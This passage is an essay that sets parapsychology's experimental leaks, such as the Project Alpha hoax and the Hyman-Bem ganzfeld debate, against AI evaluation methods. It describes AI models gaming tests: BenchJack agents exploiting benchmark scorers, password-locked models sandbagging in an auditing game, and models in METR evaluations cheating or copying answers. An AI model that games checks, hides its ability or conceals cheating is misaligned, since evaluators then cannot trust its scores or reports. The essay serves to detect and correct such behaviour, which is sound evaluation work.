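A registered plan and a protected log do not help against a leak that nobody has thought of. Evaluators can look for such leaks by having somebody attack the test before they rely on it, and by searching the results afterwards for patterns a leak would leave. Parapsychologists have tried both, although the laboratory targeted in the best-known attack had not agreed to it.

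### Two magicians in St. Louis

In 1979 Washington University in St. Louis set up a laboratory for psychical research under the physicist Peter Phillips, who was interested in people who seemed to bend metal with their minds. Two young magicians, Mike Edwards and Steve Shaw, suggested to the magician James Randi that they pose as such people. According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, the laboratory selected only these two from 300 applicants.

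Randi also sent Phillips written advice on preventing trickery, including not to let subjects change the procedure and to put out one permanently marked object at a time. The encyclopedia article *Project Alpha (hoax)* says that the laboratory instead put out many spoons, with paper labels on loops of string. IFLScience reports that Edwards and Shaw could get a result just by swapping the labels. After a swap, the weights and measurements no longer matched those taken at the start, and the investigators noted the change as possible evidence of psychic powers.

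Phillips and a colleague reported apparent effects at a conference in August 1981. By then Phillips had talked to Randi and heard a rumour that the two were tricksters, so he had added words such as "apparently" to the report. The laboratory took Randi's advice that summer. According to *The Project Alpha Papers* (Storm and Phillips, 2015), the staff saw no psychic effects under the new controls and stopped working with the pair in 1982. Randi revealed the hoax, which he called Project Alpha, in January 1983.

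Phillips objects that Randi lied to honest people, exposed them to ridicule and felt no obligation to mention the later experiments, in which nobody was fooled. He also defends starting with loose controls, because he wanted to see what the subjects could do before restricting them. He opened a video of the early sessions by saying that he did not claim it showed genuine effects and asking for advice. Exploring first is reasonable as long as nobody treats the exploration as evidence. His complaint that Randi left out the later experiments is stronger, because the difference between the loose and strict sessions is the most useful result of the affair.

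Secrecy did have one advantage, since a laboratory that expects an attack will be unusually careful, just as a model may behave better when it notices a test. But the sociologist Marcello Truzzi overheard a conversation about the hoax and told Charles Honorton, who warned the laboratory without saying how he knew.

Another sociologist, Harry Collins, suggested that experimenters openly challenge magicians to produce effects under a strict protocol. AI evaluators can do this too. They can also tell their staff that some runs will be fake without saying which ones, so they don't have to deceive anyone about the exercise itself.

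### Attacking a benchmark before a model does

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that attacks AI benchmarks by directing a coding agent to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The agent first works out how the benchmark runs and scores an attempt. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers the agent can read or a scorer that relies on output the agent can alter. Finally, it builds a working exploit, which must go through the benchmark's normal procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

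The researchers tried BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks for agents, covering programming, web browsing and other computer work. It found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. The nine included SWE-bench Verified and the benchmark OpenAI had recommended to replace it, SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified's scoring system restores the original test files before grading, but an agent could change the reported results without touching those files.

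Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Fixing dozens of single-task flaws hardly changes the number of exploitable tasks if another flaw makes every task exploitable, so evaluators should first check how well the agent is separated from the scorer.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it attacked again. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Two more rounds of attack and repair brought it below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them. Some of the other six, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained highly exploitable. Their agents and scorers were too closely connected for a patch to help, so these benchmarks would need to be redesigned. Evaluators who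 fix a leak should therefore have somebody search the repaired test for new exploits, because repeating the old attack reveals little about whether others remain.

BenchJack has ample time to study the benchmark's code, so its near-perfect scores do not mean that models cheat nearly every time they take these tests. In the US government's logs, only a small share of successes came from cheating. A score of zero means only that this attacker found no way to cheat, so evaluators should repeat the attack when stronger models come out.

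### Runs with no ability and runs with known ability

Assuming Edwards and Shaw had no psychic ability, every success in their early sessions came from a gap in the precautions. AI evaluators can look for similar gaps with a control run that gives the agent the usual environment, tools and budget but no description of the problem. If the agent succeeds anyway, the answer may be in a file it can open, the scorer may accept almost anything, or the model may remember the task from training.

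For a multiple-choice test, evaluators can show the model the options without the question. With four options, guessing should get about 50 out of 200 questions right. A model that gets 80 right is almost five standard deviations above that. It may have memorised the answers, or the correct options may be longer than the others. In either case, the score does not measure the knowledge the test is about.

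An agent may succeed without the task description even when nothing has leaked. For example, if it finds a broken program in its folder, it may sensibly guess that the task is to repair it. Evaluators should remove such hints where they can and read the transcripts of any successes. They also need enough runs, because even if none of 60 runs succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 5%.

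Evaluators can test the scorer separately by giving it answers to other tasks. If the scorer gives them credit, it is too lenient. Hyman suggested a similar check for telepathy experiments, comparing each receiver's choice with the target from someone else's session.

The opposite control uses a subject known to have the ability, so any failure must come from the test. The simplest version submits a correct solution to the scorer, which will expose many broken tasks. To check their elicitation, evaluators need a model that can do the tasks but does not show it by default. Researchers make one by password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless its input contains a secret password.

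Suppose such a model scores 70% with the password and 30% without it. Evaluators who don't have the password use all their usual methods and raise the score to 60%. They have recovered three quarters of the hidden ability, so their methods could also underestimate a model that was really sandbagging.

Someone other than the evaluator has to keep the password. As *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out, an evaluator who knows it has no need for elicitation. The researchers also trained a second locked model whose internal activity changes when the password is missing, because they assumed this would make the hidden ability harder to recover.

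AI evaluators can use this second kind of control to show that their precautions leave a real ability intact. Telepathy researchers could never run it, because nobody could supply a receiver known to be telepathic. If strict conditions produced no hits, believers could say that the conditions had suppressed psi, and sceptics could not rule this out.

### Five models, two of them sandbagging

The UK AI Security Institute and two partners used password-locked models to test whether evaluators could detect sandbagging (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team of three or four people trained five models and chose the tests. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on what. A referee enforced the rules.

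The blue team did not know how the red team had trained the models or which public models it had started from. Anyone who accidentally learned this had to say so. The teams first played a practice round with five easier models, partly to check for gaps in these information barriers. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in that round, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms.

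For the main round, the red team trained two large models to sandbag by imitating a much weaker model unless they received a password. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits to distract the blue team. For comparison, the blue team had a small model it knew to be harmless. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the models' activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each harmless model, with clear evidence for its accusations.

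| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with too many double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switching languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

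The blue team was right about one model out of five in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. In its first report, the team wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar."

The team's mistake about Yew is especially revealing because Yew was a copy of the same small model it had been given as a harmless comparison. The padding made the team expect a more capable model, so ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts was just as suspicious, and thought a score of 49.9% was so close to half that the model might have been aiming for it.

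The most useful method was to train a model on a single correct solution from the test, which raised Cedar's scores above what the password produced. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but Taylor and colleagues later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so the gain from training was a poor measure of how much Oak had been hiding. Harmless models sometimes improved too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect it.

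These gains make training an unreliable way to show that a model was sandbagging, but they matter less in a dangerous capability evaluation, where evaluators want to know how well the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier low score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training to remove possible sandbagging for now instead of relying on detection. Evaluators need permission to train the model and at least one correct solution, and they may not have a solution for the hardest tasks. Training on a solution to a different test is not a safe substitute, since it did not help against a model like Oak that sandbagged on only one kind of task.

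Two sandbaggers and one blue team are too few to estimate a general detection rate. The red team also trained the sandbaggers directly to underperform. A model that started sandbagging without such training might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might resist the training that worked here.

After the game, both teams tried more methods together, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game, because by then everyone knew which models were guilty. The same caution applies to searching finished results for leaks.

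### Targets that came up more than once

Hyman (1994), in *Anomaly or Artifact?*, searched the autoganzfeld results in this way. In these computer-run telepathy experiments at Princeton, receivers had picked the right picture or clip about 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Hyman wanted to check whether the targets had appeared in random positions at judging, but the "position" column in the data he received recorded something else, so he looked for indirect signs of poor randomisation.

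His data had 330 sessions but only 160 possible targets, and many targets came up more than once. Targets that appeared only once had a hit rate of 22% according to his text, or 25% according to his table. Targets that appeared repeatedly had a hit rate of 23% the first time and 39% after that. All of the excess over chance therefore came from second and later appearances.

The gap was much larger in sessions where the experimenter had prompted the receiver by pointing out similarities between the receiver's remarks and the clips.

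| | Target's first appearance | Later appearances |
|---|---|---|
| No prompting | 29.1% | 33.4% |
| Prompting | 14.0% | 44.5% |

Hyman thought people's preferences might be responsible. Most receivers took part only once, but experimenters ran many sessions. If the random number generator chose some clips too often, and experimenters nudged receivers towards the same clips, receivers would score extra hits without any information passing. He said he was not accusing the experimenters of knowing the target.

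A preference for familiar clips could produce this pattern even if the generator worked perfectly. Suppose one of the four clips in a set has been a target before, and the experimenter always talks the receiver into choosing it. The hit rate will be 100% when that clip is the target again and 0% otherwise. The overall rate will still be 25%, because each clip is the target a quarter of the time. The low figure for first appearances is therefore not a reliable estimate of the hit rate without repeats. Such a preference could explain the difference between the two columns, but not the overall excess unless the randomisation was also faulty.

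Bem replied in the same issue of the journal. He first calculated how many hits preferences alone should have produced. For each set of four, he multiplied the share of sessions in which a clip was the target by the share in which receivers chose it, then added up the four results. For example, if one clip is both the target and the receiver's choice in 40% of sessions, and the other three are each at 20%, the expected hit rate is

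0.4 × 0.4 + 3 × (0.2 × 0.2) = 28%.

When he used these figures instead of a fixed 25%, the average hit rate across the 40 sets fell only from 31.5% to 30.7%. He also compared how often receivers chose the same clip when it was the target (29%) and when it was a decoy (22%).

Bem then recovered the missing positions from the original computer files. The target was most often the third clip, while receivers tended to choose the first or last, so this bias slightly reduced the number of hits. Positions this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in 20, so Hyman still had some reason to worry about the randomisation.

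None of these calculations explains why repeated targets did better. Bem suggested that time might be the cause, since a target's second appearance always comes later than its first. By the later sessions, the experimenters had more practice, the laboratory had invited some successful receivers back, and prompting had begun. For example, 20 students from the Juilliard performing arts school scored 50%. All had received prompting and 15 had repeated targets, so nobody can say whether talent, prompting or repetition made the difference. Hyman found his pattern in almost every subset he tried, but neither man reported comparing new and repeated targets from the same period, which would have been a fairer test.

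Bem also pointed out that Hyman had often criticised parapsychologists for searching their data without a hypothesis and then announcing whatever they found. Bem suggested calling the pattern the "Hyman Effect" if it turned out to be real.

The criticism is fair but does not invalidate the result. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between first and later appearances about once in 1,500 attempts. Even if Hyman had tried 20 unrelated comparisons, the probability of finding one that strong by chance would be only about 1%. The evidence that prompting widened the gap is weaker, because chance would produce it about once in 110 attempts, and 20 comparisons would raise the probability to about 17%. Hyman also had a reason to examine repetition and prompting, because both could reveal the effects of people's preferences.

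AI evaluators who look for leaks by comparing old questions with new ones should give both sets to the same model at the same time. Newer models are better at almost everything, so comparing results from different times can also be misleading.

Evaluators can avoid Bem's criticism by listing the comparisons they will make before they see the results. To search more freely, they can look for patterns in half the runs and then check them in the other half. The check is less precise because it uses only half the runs. In Hyman's data, the 16-point difference had a standard error of about 5 points, which would have been about 7 in half the sessions.

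### Whether the flawed studies did better

If leaks produced the hits in the earlier ganzfeld experiments, we might expect studies with more flaws to have scored higher. Hyman thought they had. According to Skeptical Inquirer's (1983) report of a conference in Cambridge, he described a "strong association". Honorton disagreed, partly because he and Hyman judged some studies differently.

Harris and Rosenthal tested the idea on the 28 studies that Honorton had pooled. In the *Postscript* to their review, they accepted all of Hyman's judgements about which studies had flaws, including disputed ones about how Sargent's laboratory had randomised its targets. They considered six flaws, covering documentation, feedback, randomisation, security, the use of a single target picture and statistics. They then looked for the combination of flaws that best predicted the studies' results.

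The best combination of the six flaws had a correlation of 0.46 with the results. With that many flaws and only 28 studies, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance more than half the time. Three of the flaws were associated with better results and three with worse. None of the 36 tests of individual flaws was significant.

This counts against the idea that these flaws had a large effect, but a moderate effect is easy to miss in a small set of studies. With 28 studies, the correlation between one flaw and the results must reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, researchers would miss it about two times out of three.

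The analysis also can't detect a flaw that all the studies share. Suppose the experimenter could overhear the sender in every laboratory, and this added 8 points to every hit rate. There would be no clean studies to compare with, so the correlation would be zero even if the leak had produced all the extra hits. Likewise, when nine out of ten benchmarks are almost completely open to exploits, we can't learn how much the exploits matter by comparing their scores.

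Errors in the list of flaws would weaken the correlation further. Hyman's scheme gave the same mark to a laboratory that had skipped a precaution and to one that had described it inadequately, so some careful studies with poor reports counted as flawed. A study could also get a clean mark because nobody had noticed its problem, as with the sender's wall at Princeton.

A strong correlation would not have proved that leaks caused the hits either, because careless laboratories may differ from careful ones in other ways. In an editorial in Zetetic Scholar (1987), Truzzi argued that the possibility of error makes an experiment much less convincing but does not show that the error happened. A critic who says that a particular error produced the result must also provide evidence.

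AI evaluators can therefore stop relying on a score as soon as they find a serious leak, without proving that the model used it. But to correct the score, they need to know which runs the leak affected.

### Correcting a score

METR makes such corrections when it estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert takes to complete it. METR runs each task six times and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It uses AI models, keyword searches and checks by staff to find runs in which the model may have cheated. Several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the scores.

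For GPT-5.4, this review cut the estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. Disqualifying relatively few runs can cause a drop that large. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become five times as long. Its time horizon would drop from 13 hours to 6 if its success rate on 13-hour tasks fell from 50% to about 34%, which would require reviewers to disqualify about a third of its successes on tasks of that length.

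When evaluators disqualify a success because the model cheated, they still don't know whether it could have solved the task honestly. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history of the code it was repairing. Its score falls to about 61% if evaluators count those answers as failures, and to about 77% if they exclude those problems from the total. The right figure depends on how many of those problems the model could have solved by itself.

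The choice made far more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) caught cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

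Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's limits, so it was not a neutral compromise. METR had few such tasks to begin with. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in its collection take people 16 hours or more.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the general trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. This was reasonable, but METR had to rely on the developer's figures because its own test had failed.

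The best correction is to close the leak and rerun the affected tasks, as Anthropic did after its model found answers online. This works when evaluators know how the model cheated and can prevent it without changing the task.

If the evaluators can't rerun the tasks, they should report two scores, one counting the cheating as failure and the other counting it as success. Whether that range is narrow enough depends on the decision it informs. If the danger threshold were 20 hours, GPT-5.4 would be below it with either score, 6 hours or 13, so the uncertainty about cheating would not change the verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol would be below the threshold at 11 hours but far above it at 270, so the evaluators would not have ruled out the danger and should not report the lower score as if they had.

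Evaluators should discard a score if they can't tell which runs a leak affected, or if it affected most of the tasks that matter for the decision. They should still publish the discarded score, because otherwise they could hide results they found awkward. OpenAI recommends that reports show which apparent successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those judgements.

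Even a careful correction removes only the cheating that reviewers notice. Evaluators can estimate how much reviewers miss by adding transcripts of known cheating, such as runs of BenchJack's exploits, to the set under review. Suppose a model appears to succeed in 40 of 100 runs and reviewers disqualify 10. If they catch only two thirds of the planted cases, the model probably cheated in about 15 runs, and its honest success rate is closer to 25% than to 30%. This estimate assumes that the planted cheating is as easy to spot as the model's own. If the model tries to hide its cheating, the estimate will overstate the share that reviewers catch.
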